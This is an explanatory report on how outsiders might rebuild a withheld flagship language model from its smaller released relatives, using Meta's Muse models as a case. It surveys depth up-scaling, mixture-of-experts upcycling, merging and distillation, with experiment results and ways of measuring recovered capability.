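# Approximating a withheld flagship AI model from the smaller released models of its family

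## Withheld flagships, released smaller models and how to measure what is recovered

A large language model is a program that continues text, and what it can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually train models in families, whose members differ in size but share a generation, data and training methods. They often publish the weights of the smaller members, so that anyone can download, run and retrain them, but withhold those of the flagship, the most capable member. Some developers sell access to the flagship through an API, an interface that returns the model's outputs but not its weights, while others keep it entirely in-house. How much of the flagship's capability can outsiders rebuild from its smaller relatives, and how does the cost compare with that of pretraining a large model themselves?

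Meta's Muse family is a real example of a withheld flagship with a smaller released model. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta's earlier models had come with downloadable weights, but Muse Spark ran inside Meta's own products, with a private API preview for select partners (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to the model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, Meta had distilled Glimmer from Muse Spark, meaning it trained the small model on the outputs of the large one. Anyone with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory could now run Glimmer. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* pointed out that Muse Spark was still available only through Meta's API.

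That arrangement lasted two months. On 15 October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Three days earlier it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it offers through its API without releasing the weights.

### Why developers withhold a flagship

Safety is the reason for withholding models that developers have documented in most detail. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff test a frontier model, typically before adding safeguards, for the help it could give with catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and for signs that people could lose control of it. A model is rated moderate or lower risk if it could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's threat scenarios, and Meta may then deploy it. It is rated high risk if deploying it could substantially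 contribute to one, and Meta may then deploy it only after testing safeguards and finding that they reduce the risk to moderate. It is rated critical if even continuing to develop it could contribute to a scenario, or if deploying it would enable a scenario that nothing else could, with no adequate safeguard in the planned setting.

The same model can pass this test as a hosted service but fail it as a download. For a closed deployment, Meta assumes that attackers can only send prompts through the API. For an open-weight release, it assumes that they can also train the model further. That training may remove refusals that hold up against clever prompts, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and rate limits on Meta's servers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that the model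 "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly biological risk, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. For the October release, Meta did more safety post-training and judged that the model met its thresholds. The company seems to decide separately for each version. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3, it still planned to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

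Revenue is another reason to withhold a flagship. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that while Meta gave its Llama models away, rivals earned more by selling access to proprietary ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that competitors absorb innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, a developer that sells access first and publishes the weights some months later gives up rather little. The wait can be much shorter, as when Alibaba (2026) put its flagship Qwen3.8-Max on an API in August and scheduled the weights for the following week.

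Developers sometimes withhold a flagship because it is not good enough. Meta planned to show Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model of its previous generation, in April 2025, then postponed it to June and then to the autumn. *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reports that some employees doubted the model improved enough on its predecessors to justify a release. Anyone trying to match a withheld flagship should therefore first ask how far ahead of the released models in its family it is.

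Zuckerberg also criticizes withholding. In an interview covered in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he said that control by a small number of labs worries him more than wide access does, though he conceded that Meta does not open everything either. Developers who withhold models for safety fear that the capability will reach people whom nobody can monitor or cut off. Both fears rest on the assumption that outsiders cannot close the gap by themselves. If they can do so cheaply, withholding does little more than delay them, and power is less concentrated than Zuckerberg describes. Otherwise, withholding does protect against misuse, but it also concentrates power.

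A developer can close an API account, or patch or switch off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall released weights once others have copied them. Hugging Face, the site that hosts Glimmer, showed 136,783 downloads in a month for one compressed version alone. Approving the release of a small model therefore also means approving whatever others may later build from it, without having seen it.

This bears on Meta's safety assessment of Glimmer. Meta held that the model falls outside its definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. It inferred that Glimmer's cyber and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower, because Muse Spark 1.0 had received that rating and Glimmer is broadly weaker. That inference would still hold if someone retrained Glimmer to match Muse Spark 1.0, but it would not apply to a more capable version. For chemical and biological risk,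 the area that had worried Wang, Meta tested Glimmer directly and found it about level with other models of its size. Those results are for the model as released. How much they would change if an outsider enlarged and retrained it depends on how well the rebuilding methods work.

### With an API and without one

What outsiders can try depends on whether they can query the flagship. If they can, they can collect its outputs and train on them. Some APIs also return part of the logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen text. Outsiders can also run benchmarks on the flagship to measure how far behind it their own models are. Muse Spark was open to outside queries in August 2026. Access can also be partial. A preview for select partners shuts out almost everyone, and Meta limits Muse Wonder Full, the larger sibling of Muse Wonder,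 to subscribers of its Muse Code product (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*).

If outsiders cannot query the flagship, as with Behemoth during its postponements, they cannot distil from it because they have no outputs to train on. They can still enlarge the smaller released model, merge it with other models or train it further on ordinary data. They can also distil from another company's flagship, but that makes their model more like that flagship than the withheld one.

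Outsiders also cannot measure a withheld model's performance, because only its developer can run it. Meta claimed that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, but outsiders could not verify this. Kahn recalls that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published scores, which is a reason to treat the Behemoth claim with caution.

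The two situations are not fully separate, though, because a developer can use a withheld flagship to train the models it releases. Meta used Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, before any release of Behemoth itself. Part of a flagship's capability can thus reach the public through its released relatives, even while the public cannot query the flagship. Outsiders then start from a better model, but they may have less to gain from using the same teacher afterwards.

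### What a language model consists of

The dimensions in Glimmer's model card help show how such a model works. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 202,048. The model turns each token into a list of 6,656 numbers and passes the lists through 52 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. The feed-forward block then transforms each position's list separately by multiplying it with large tables of numbers. After the last layer, the model produces its logits, and the software uses them to pick the next token.

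The parameters, also called weights, are the entries in all these tables. Most of them are in the feed-forward blocks. Each of Glimmer's 52 feed-forward blocks has three tables of 6,656 by 19,968 entries, which makes about 0.4 billion parameters per block. Together, the blocks contain roughly 21 billion of the model's 29.6 billion parameters.

Glimmer is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. An MoE's total parameters therefore far exceed its active parameters, the ones it uses for a single token. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion total and 42 billion active. The size ratio between a flagship and a smaller model can depend heavily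 on which count is used. Muse Spark Open is about 28 times as large as Glimmer by total parameters but only 1.4 times as large by active parameters.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. Its accuracy is measured by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is ln 4, about 1.39. If it gives a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Post-training then uses curated examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well. A flagship's benchmark results reflect both stages, so outsiders who match its pretraining loss may still fall short of its scores because they lack the post-training.

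Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per active parameter for each training token. Running a token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. A dense model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens (an invented figure; Meta's model card for Glimmer gives no token count) would need 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An MoE model with 42 billion active parameters would need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the same tokens. Its hundreds of billions of inactive parameters take up memory but add almost nothing to this total. The estimate leaves out some computation, including attention over very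 long texts, the practice attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning and, in distillation, running the teacher to produce its outputs.

### Four methods of rebuilding

Depth up-scaling makes a model deeper by duplicating some of its trained layers, stacking the copies with the originals, and continuing pretraining until all the layers work together.

Upcycling turns a dense model into an MoE model. The builder copies each feed-forward block several times to make the experts, adds a router, and trains the model further so that the experts become different from one another.

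Merging combines the weights of trained models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across the models. It needs little or no further training, but the models must usually share an architecture and often must also have been trained from the same earlier model.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, either the text alone or the logits. It is the only one of the four methods that uses the flagship directly, and it does not by itself make the student larger.

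Builders can combine these methods, for instance by upcycling a released model and then distilling into the result. Extra size alone adds no new ability, though. If someone copied every feed-forward block in Glimmer into eight experts, the total would rise from 30 billion parameters to about 175 billion, but the eight experts in each layer would be identical. Any gain would have to come from further training, which takes compute.

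### Recovered share

The natural way to score a rebuild is to ask how much of the distance to the flagship it covered:

recovered share = (rebuilt score − starting score) ÷ (flagship score − starting score)

Suppose the released model scores 40 on a hypothetical benchmark and the flagship scores 80. If outsiders enlarge and retrain the released model and it then scores 60, they have gained 20 of the 40 points between the two models, so the recovered share is 50%.

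*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (Chaganti, 2026) used the same ratio under the name "gap-closure". The study trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on an 8-billion-parameter teacher's outputs for 401 news articles. The task was to write a short summary of each article and assign labels such as tone and urgency. A panel of three other models judged the results on 93 new articles. On overall summary quality, the student closed 58% of the gap between its untrained self and the teacher. On the separate checks behind that figure, the share ranged from 12% for faithfulness to the article to 92% for getting the length right. Reporting only the length check would therefore suggest a nearly complete recovery, even though the student had barely become more faithful. The study was small and its task narrow, so its percentages are not evidence about flagships, but the spread is a reason not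 to rely on any single figure.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the starting model is already close to the flagship. If the starting model scores 78 and the flagship 80, a rebuilt model that scores 79 has recovered 50% of the gap. Getting one more question in a hundred right or wrong by chance would change that figure to 100% or 0%. Chaganti therefore reported the difference in points next to every ratio, which seems like the minimum to expect.

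The share can also exceed 100%. In Chaganti's study, the student passed the teacher on the urgency label, but only because the reference labels were so skewed. A rebuilt model can also be truly better than the flagship on a subject its builders trained it for, and still trail everywhere else. Shares above 100% can make averages misleading. For example, if the released model scores 88 on a second invented benchmark, the flagship 90 and the rebuilt model 91, the shares on the two benchmarks are 50% and 150%. Their mean is 100%, as if the rebuilt model fully matched the flagship. Adding up the points from both benchmarks first gives 23 gained out of a gap of 42, or 55%. The second calculation is more sensible, and readers should check which one an author used.

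A subtler problem is identifying what caused the gain. Chaganti counted distillation as useful only where the student beat cheaper treatments of the same small model. On summary quality, the student led the untrained model by 16.8 points when software forced that model's output into the right format, but by only 4.9 points when the model's prompt included a few worked examples. A better prompt could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of training. Enlarged models need a similar control. If a builder duplicates layers and then trains on another trillion tokens, the fair comparison is the original model after the same extra training, since that training might have produced the gain without the added layers.

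### Compute-equivalent gain

A recovered share counts every point equally, but points near the top of a benchmark tend to take more compute to gain than points in the middle. The second measure therefore converts the rebuilt model's score into the compute a developer would need to reach it with a from-scratch model, one trained from random weights. Dividing that amount by the compute that went into the released model gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the rebuild in effect multiplied the original training compute.

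Suppose that on the first invented benchmark, models trained from scratch score 40 points with 10²³ FLOP, 60 with 10²⁴ and 80 with 10²⁵. The rebuilt model, at 60 points, then performs as well as a model trained from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times the compute equivalent of the released model and a tenth of the flagship's. It is correct to say either that the outsiders have recovered half the points between the released model and the flagship or that they have reached a tenth of the flagship's compute, but the second description makes them seem much further from the flagship.

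The same conversion shows whether the extra training saved compute. If the outsiders used 10²³ FLOP for it, they got a model that would have taken 10²⁴ FLOP to train from scratch. They needed less because someone else had already trained the released model. If they used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, training from scratch would have taken less compute, however high the recovered share.

This measure needs more evidence, because drawing the curve takes several from-scratch models of different sizes, and developers seldom publish those. Near a flagship, it usually also requires extrapolating beyond the largest model on the curve. The curve also applies only to one training recipe at one time. According to Kahn, Meta reported that the methods behind Muse Spark match the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. The same rebuilt model would thus equal a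 10²⁴ FLOP run under the old recipe but a run of less than 10²³ FLOP under the new one.

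## Experiments that add layers to a smaller model

The simplest way to enlarge a released model is to add layers. Every layer takes in lists of numbers and puts out lists of the same length, so any layer can follow any other, and software that runs the original model will also run the enlarged one. The extra layers help only after further training, so the main question is how much the enlarged model needs to match one of the same size trained from scratch.

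### SOLAR 10.7B

The term depth up-scaling comes from *SOLAR 10.7B*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) at the South Korean company Upstage. They took two copies of Mistral 7B, a released model with 32 layers, and removed the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other. They then stacked layers 9 to 32 of the second copy on top of layers 1 to 24 of the first and continued pretraining. The resulting model had 10.7 billion parameters and 48 layers, with layers 9 to 24 of Mistral 7B occurring twice. They chose 48 layers mainly because of their hardware.

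The joined model is worse than the original at first. In Mistral 7B, layer 9 learned to work on the output of layer 8. At the seam of the joined model, the second layer 9 receives the output of layer 24 instead, and every layer above it works on the distorted result. *LESA* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage on other models using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Joining Llama 3 8B to itself by the SOLAR recipe raised its perplexity from 5.20 to 7.81, a rise in loss from 1.65 to 2.06. That model still works, but the same operation on Qwen2.5-32B made the perplexity infinite.

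Kim and colleagues saw performance recover quickly once training resumed. One likely reason is that 46 of the joined model's 47 connections between neighbouring layers are the same as in Mistral 7B. Layers also add their results to the lists passing through them instead of replacing them, so much of the earlier information survives a badly placed layer. Kim and colleagues themselves attribute the quick recovery to a smaller jump at the seam. Stacking two whole copies would have fed layer 32 into layer 1, a jump of 31 positions. Cutting 8 layers from each side of the seam reduces the jump to 15, which they believe training can repair faster. They did not train a plainly doubled model to check this, and they did not try any number other than 8, because continued pretraining took too long and cost too much.

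SOLAR averaged 66.04 on the six benchmarks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, against 60.97 for Mistral 7B. Most of that 5-point gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was about 2.6 points. The same results table includes Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model from the developer of Mistral 7B, so a recovered share can be calculated. SOLAR covered 68% of the distance from Mistral 7B to Mixtral on average and 90% on GSM8K, but only 17% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge.

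It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the added layers, because Kim and colleagues neither trained a 48-layer model from scratch nor gave the original 32-layer Mistral 7B the same further training. They also do not report what data or how many tokens they used for the continued pretraining. A large gain in maths and a small one in general knowledge would be expected if the new data contained a lot of maths, and the 32-layer model might have improved almost as much with the same data. SOLAR therefore shows that a lengthened model can outperform the original, but it gives no figure for the compute saved.

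### Adding layers without damaging the model

Later methods try to avoid the initial drop. LLaMA Pro, which Wu and colleagues published in 2024, inserts layers that have no effect at first. As *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) describes it, the builder divides the model into groups of neighbouring layers, copies the top layer or layers of each group and inserts the copies just above. In each copy, the builder sets the last tables of the attention and feed-forward blocks to zero. Each layer adds its result to the lists passing through it, so a copy whose result is zero leaves them unchanged, and the longer model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the original. The builder then trains only the new layers. This training changes the zeros, which it can do as long as the tables before them contain ordinary numbers.

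LESA predicts the weights of a new layer to insert between two existing ones. Yang and colleagues used a standard matrix decomposition to describe each layer of Llama 3 8B as a mixture of shared components, then trained a small neural network to predict a layer's mixture from those of the layers below and above it. The 32 layers provided only 30 training examples, one for each run of three consecutive layers, and training took less than five minutes. The network then generated 16 new layers for the upper half of the model, expanding it to 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters. Right after the new layers were inserted, perplexity was 6.35, better than the SOLAR recipe's 7.81 but worse than the original model's 5.20.

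Yang and colleagues trained the enlarged models on recent Wikipedia text for 6,000 steps, or roughly 1.5 billion tokens. Over a set of benchmarks, LESA averaged 64.3, LLaMA Pro 62.7 and the SOLAR recipe 47.9. On MMLU the SOLAR recipe reached 43.7, while the original SOLAR model, built from a different base, scored 65.5. Evidently 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia are far too few to repair the seam, so it matters a good deal that the SOLAR paper doesn't give its token count.

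Cao and colleagues address a different problem with copied and averaged layers. The neurons, the individual units within a layer, are in arbitrary order. The 500th neuron in one layer may have the same function as the 2,000th in the next, so averaging the two layers entry by entry mixes unrelated functions. Cao and colleagues paired neurons with similar weights using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. They then averaged the matched layers and set the last tables to zero, as in LLaMA Pro. They also ran the most useful comparison of these methods, training every enlarged model and the original, unenlarged model on the same 1.5 billion tokens of educational web text. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

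| Method | Llama 3.2, 1B to 1.72B | Llama 3.1, 8B to 11.5B | Qwen3, 8B to 11.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size, trained further | 48.6 | 66.3 | 73.6 |
| SOLAR recipe | 48.0 | 64.2 | 72.4 |
| LLaMA Pro | 50.6 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| LESA | 51.5 | 68.8 | 73.8 |
| Optimal transport | 52.0 | 68.8 | 74.5 |

With all three base models, the SOLAR recipe did worse than leaving the model at its original size. The other three methods did better than the original-size model, by up to 3.4 points with the smallest model but by less than 1 point with Qwen3. The extra layers may explain little of even these gains, because those three methods trained only the new layers. The original-size and SOLAR runs trained every parameter, which can overwrite knowledge from earlier training. A fairer control would also have frozen most of the original model.

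Two further results in the same paper suggest that protecting old knowledge explains much of the difference. First, the contents of the new layers hardly mattered. In the 11.5-billion-parameter Llama model, plain copies with zeroed last tables scored 68.82, against 68.84 for optimal transport, and layers filled with random numbers scored 68.43 when their last tables were also zeroed. Second, the training may have made the models slightly worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 7.33 before any training, and afterwards it was 7.73 for the optimal-transport model and 8.35 for the model at its original size. If both measurements used the same text, the enlarged model's advantage was mainly that training damaged it less. Cao and colleagues do not list benchmark scores for the untouched Llama model, so their results do not show whether enlarging and training it improved it at all.

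### Growth during pretraining

Other experiments do include from-scratch baselines. Researchers train a small model themselves, enlarge it partway through and compare the whole run with one that used the large model from the start. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a 400-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. This took about as much compute as training the large model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They tested four ways of filling the new parameters (copying, a learned mapping, zeros and random numbers), both for adding layers and for widening existing ones.

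Stacking whole copies of the small model worked best. A model trained from scratch needed 49% more compute to reach the same loss as the stacked model, and it averaged 50.1 on the benchmarks against the stacked model's 52.8. Adding random layers was slower than starting from scratch, and none of the four ways of widening the model helped. Stacking kept its advantage in larger models. A stacked 7-billion-parameter model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a from-scratch model reached after 300 billion, about 35% fewer. These figures include the compute used to train the small model, but leaving it out would barely change the result, because training a model a quarter of the size on 10 billion tokens takes as much compute as training the full-size model on 2.5 billion.

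Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid a seam where the last layer feeds into a copy of the first. Du and colleagues' stacked models contain three such seams, but these caused no lasting harm once the models had trained on hundreds of billions more tokens. A smooth start seems to matter mostly to builders who can train the enlarged model only briefly.

Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, went much further by starting with a GPT-2-style model that had no layers, only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into token scores. After 80% of the training steps, Bu added 60 layers with random weights, which took the model from 0.15 billion to 7 billion parameters. Its final loss was within 0.2% of that of a 60-layer model trained from scratch for the same number of steps. By the compute formula, the first 80% of the steps used about 0.8 × 0.15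 ÷ 7, or 1.7%, of the compute needed to train the 60-layer model from scratch. The last 20% used another 20%, for a total of about 22%.

The small model's training did help. When Bu trained a large model from scratch for only as many steps as the enlarged model had received after its growth, the large model ended with a clearly higher loss. In a 12-layer version that started from one layer, the enlarged model needed about 16 billion tokens to catch up with the from-scratch run, whether he enlarged it after 10% of the steps or after 60%. If this also held for released models, it would help outsiders, because someone else has already completed a very long first phase of training and catching up would take a fixed number of tokens.

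Bu's method may not work on a released model. Training normally ends with a phase in which the developer lowers the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards zero. The method worked when Bu added the layers while the learning rate was still high, but when he added them after it had fallen, the enlarged model did not catch up. A released model has usually been through that final phase. Outsiders can raise the learning rate again, as anyone who continues pretraining has to, but this can undo part of what the model has learned, and Bu did not test how well adding layers works after such an increase.

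Bu also warns that many published savings leave out the compute used to train the small model. He includes Du and colleagues in this criticism, but they state that they added that compute to all their totals. FLM-101B is the largest grown model that either paper mentions. As Du and colleagues point out, its developers had no from-scratch model to compare it with, so nobody knows how much compute the growth saved.

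### Widening and the value of a free base

A model can also grow in width, which makes each token's list longer and the tables larger. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer. Du and colleagues found no benefit from this, but Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) did, using a more careful method in *μpscaling Small Models*. They duplicate every neuron and scale down the weights that read from the duplicates, so that the wide model computes exactly what the narrow one did. They prove that if the settings of the training algorithm are also rescaled, the wide model trains exactly as the narrow one would have. The extra width would then be useless, because the duplicates would always receive identical adjustments. They therefore add a little random noise to the weights so that the duplicates can become different. To choose the amount of noise and the learning rate, they run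 trials on much smaller models and reuse the best values.

Their largest test used a 12-layer GPT-2 model, which they widened from 160 to 320 numbers per attention head. They trained the narrow model on 5 billion tokens, widened it, and compared it with a wide model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. Training the narrow model took 10.6 million TFLOP (trillion floating-point operations). The widened model then needed 6.5 million to match the final loss of the from-scratch model, which had used 37.9 million.

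With the base counted: 37.9 ÷ (10.6 + 6.5) ≈ 2.2

With the base free: 37.9 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 5.8

Widening cuts training compute by a factor of 2.2 for a developer that has to train both models, and by a factor of 5.8 for outsiders who download the narrow model. The outsiders' compute-equivalent gain is 37.9 ÷ 10.6, or about 3.6, and their extra training takes 0.6 times as much compute as training the narrow model.

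Counting the search for good settings reduces these savings. Ma and colleagues ran 25 small trials that used 19.7 million TFLOP in total, more than training the narrow model and widening it combined. For an outsider who gets the narrow model without having to train it, counting the trials lowers the saving from 5.8 times to 1.4 times. Counting both the trials and the narrow model's training lowers it to about 1.03 times. This last figure understates the saving for a large project, because the trials stay small while the main run grows. It also leaves out the small search that the from-scratch run relied on. Still, someone who widens only one model of this size would save very little.

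The factor of 5.8 also comes from an early stage of training. Du and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, or about 8 billion tokens for a model with 410 million parameters. By that rule, Ma and colleagues' wide model, which has more than a billion parameters, should have been trained on over 20 billion tokens, but it was trained on 5 billion. A model trained from scratch on so little text is easy to match. The scaling laws discussed later bear on whether a head start keeps its value over trillions of tokens.

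Ma and colleagues' noise trials suggest that much of the widened model's advantage over training from scratch came from starting with a trained model. With almost no noise, the widened model is in effect the narrow model trained for longer, and it ended with a loss "not far from" that of the properly widened one, though the extra width did help. With the base counted, the saving varied between tasks, from 1.3 times for an image classifier to 8.5 times for a small network trained on tabular data. The widened image classifier also did worse than the from-scratch one on unseen images.

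### How far this reaches towards a flagship

None of these experiments quite reproduces the outsiders' situation. Du, Bu, Ma and their colleagues measured savings against from-scratch models, but they enlarged small models they had trained themselves on the same data as the large ones. The Upstage, LESA and optimal transport experiments enlarged finished, released models, as outsiders would, but had no from-scratch models for comparison. The savings of 1.5 to 5.8 times were therefore measured under favourable conditions. Applying them to a finished release is a guess, though a reasonable one if the model is enlarged only modestly.

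The from-scratch models are also much easier to match than a flagship. They have the same size and training data as the enlarged model, whereas a flagship may have better data and has usually had extensive post-training. In SOLAR, enlarging and further pretraining raised Mistral 7B's average score by 5.1 points, and post-training added 8.2 more. The resulting SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct averaged 74.2, slightly above the 73.6 of Qwen 72B, which is nearly seven times its size but had only been pretrained. But SOLAR scored 66.2 on MMLU against Qwen's 77.4, and post-training had changed SOLAR's MMLU score by less than a point. Outsiders who match a flagship's average score in this way may still be far behind it on tests of knowledge.

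Most of the growth was also small. SOLAR and the models in the LESA and optimal-transport tests grew by a factor of roughly 1.5. Yang and colleagues at most tripled the parameter count, and they note that much deeper models normally need wider layers too. Bu grew a model much more, from 0.15 to 7 billion parameters, but he still trained the large model for a fifth of a full pretraining run, which would take an enormous amount of compute at flagship scale.

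A SOLAR-sized step would take Muse Glimmer from 52 layers to 78 and from 30 billion parameters to about 43 billion, roughly matching Muse Spark Open's active parameter count. Reaching Muse Spark Open's total of 816 billion by depth alone would require more than 1,400 layers.

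## Experiments that turn a dense model into a mixture of experts

Placing copies of a feed-forward block side by side adds parameters much faster than stacking layers does. With 39 copies of every feed-forward block, Muse Glimmer would grow from 30 billion parameters to about 817 billion, nearly the same total as Muse Spark Open, while keeping its 52 layers. The copies would not improve the model until someone trained it further.

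### The procedure

The method comes from *Sparse Upcycling* by Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google. The builder copies a trained dense model's attention blocks and token tables unchanged, then replaces the feed-forward block in some or all layers with several identical copies, which become the experts. Each of these layers also gets a router, a small table of initially random numbers that turns the list of numbers representing a token into one score per expert. The software converts the scores into weights, sends the token to the highest-scoring experts (usually two) and computes the weighted sum of their outputs. The builder then resumes pretraining, which adjusts the whole model together, including the routers and experts.

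Mistral 7B, the model that Upstage lengthened into SOLAR, shows how the sizes work out. It has 7.2 billion parameters, about 5.6 billion of them in feed-forward blocks and 1.6 billion elsewhere. With eight experts per layer and two used for each token, and leaving out the tiny routers:

total parameters: 1.6 + 8 × 5.6 = 46.4 billion

active parameters: 1.6 + 2 × 5.6 = 12.8 billion

With less rounding, the total is nearly 47 billion. Mixtral 8x7B, from the developer of Mistral 7B, has the same dimensions, and *Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists it at 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. The "8x7B" in its name suggests 56 billion, but the total is lower because the experts share one set of attention blocks. According to *OLMoE* (2024), Mixtral is reportedly an upcycled model, though its developer has published few details.

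Each token now passes through 12.8 billion parameters instead of 7.2 billion, so training on it takes about 1.8 times as much compute. To avoid this, a builder can use one expert per token, or cut each feed-forward block into slices and use many small experts. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024), He, Khattar and colleagues found that when they simply sliced and copied the blocks of an Nvidia model, its loss rose sharply and never returned to the original level. The router could pick several copies of one slice and none of another, and the router's weights shrank the experts' outputs. They solved these problems by setting up the router to pick exactly one copy of every slice at first, and by scaling up the experts' weights to offset the shrinkage. Nvidia's training software now includes this method, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models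 with Megatron Core* (2026).

### Why the copies have to diverge

Suppose the router gives a token's two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If both experts compute the same output E, the layer's output is 0.7E + 0.3E = E, as in the dense model. Any other pair of experts, or weights that add up to 1, would give the same result. The upcycled model therefore starts at the dense model's loss, without the damage that the SOLAR recipe causes at the seam. However, the 39 billion parameters added to Mistral 7B in the example above contribute nothing yet.

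The copies become different during training because the router sends them different tokens. If the router keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the others hardly learn, so builders add a penalty for uneven use. When He and colleagues left the penalty out, some experts stopped receiving tokens and training stalled early.

Even with a penalty, the experts may not specialise. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) looked at which experts handled Japanese, English and code in a plainly upcycled model. When they applied the penalty to the model as a whole, the router always chose the same two experts in each layer. When they applied it to each layer separately, tokens of every kind spread almost evenly over the experts. But in an MoE trained from scratch, particular experts handled most of the Japanese, the English or the code.

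The learning rate also affects how far the copies move. He et al. upcycled Nemotron 2B, a small Nvidia model, and measured the cosine similarity between its experts and the original feed-forward blocks, which is 1 if their weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. At the low learning rate from the end of pretraining, the similarity stayed close to 1 and progress soon levelled off. When they raised the rate back to its original peak, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7, and the model ended with a lower loss. In experiments by Wei et al., too, the upcycled model with the most similar experts performed worst.

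This partly settles a doubt left by Bu's work, in which layers added after the learning rate had fallen never caught up. Nemotron 2B had finished its training, yet raising the rate again helped and did not cause forgetting. But He and colleagues used text from the model's original training. Outsiders rarely have a developer's original data, so forgetting may be a bigger problem for them.

The longer a dense model has been trained, the more slowly the experts copied from it diverge. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) fits a formula to this effect and suggests that the copied weights are already so close to a good solution that they are hard to separate with further training. Developers now train many small models for far longer than their size requires, which makes these models better to use but harder to upcycle.

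### Gains over the dense starting model

Researchers compare an upcycled model either with the dense model it came from, preferably after the same extra training, or with an MoE of the same shape trained from scratch. The first comparison shows whether outsiders should add experts to a downloaded model or just keep training it. The second shows whether starting from the downloaded model reduces the training needed to produce a large one. This second comparison is more relevant to rebuilding a flagship, because the alternative is to pretrain a large model from random weights.

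Upcycled models usually outperform their dense counterparts. Komatsuzaki and colleagues upcycled T5, a family of Google models that learn by filling gaps in text. After additional training that used about half as much compute as the original training, the upcycled T5 Base and T5 Large beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. After very short additional training, there was almost no difference. They also made T5 Base deeper by repeating its layers until it took about as long to run as the upcycled model. The deeper model soon improved on the original but stayed behind the upcycled one. When little extra compute is available, adding experts may therefore help more than adding layers, though this comparison used T5 Base, which has well under a billion parameters.

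In the largest controlled test, He et al. started with Nemotron-4 15B, a dense model that Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. They trained three versions on the same additional 1 trillion tokens: the dense model, an upcycled model with 64 small experts that used the same compute per token as the dense model, and an upcycled model with eight full-size experts that used two per token.

| Version of Nemotron-4 15B | Validation loss | MMLU |
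|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.623 | 59.3 |
| Dense, trained further | 1.377 | 65.3 |
| Upcycled, same compute per token | 1.320 | 66.2 |
| Upcycled, two full-size experts per token | 1.306 | 67.6 |

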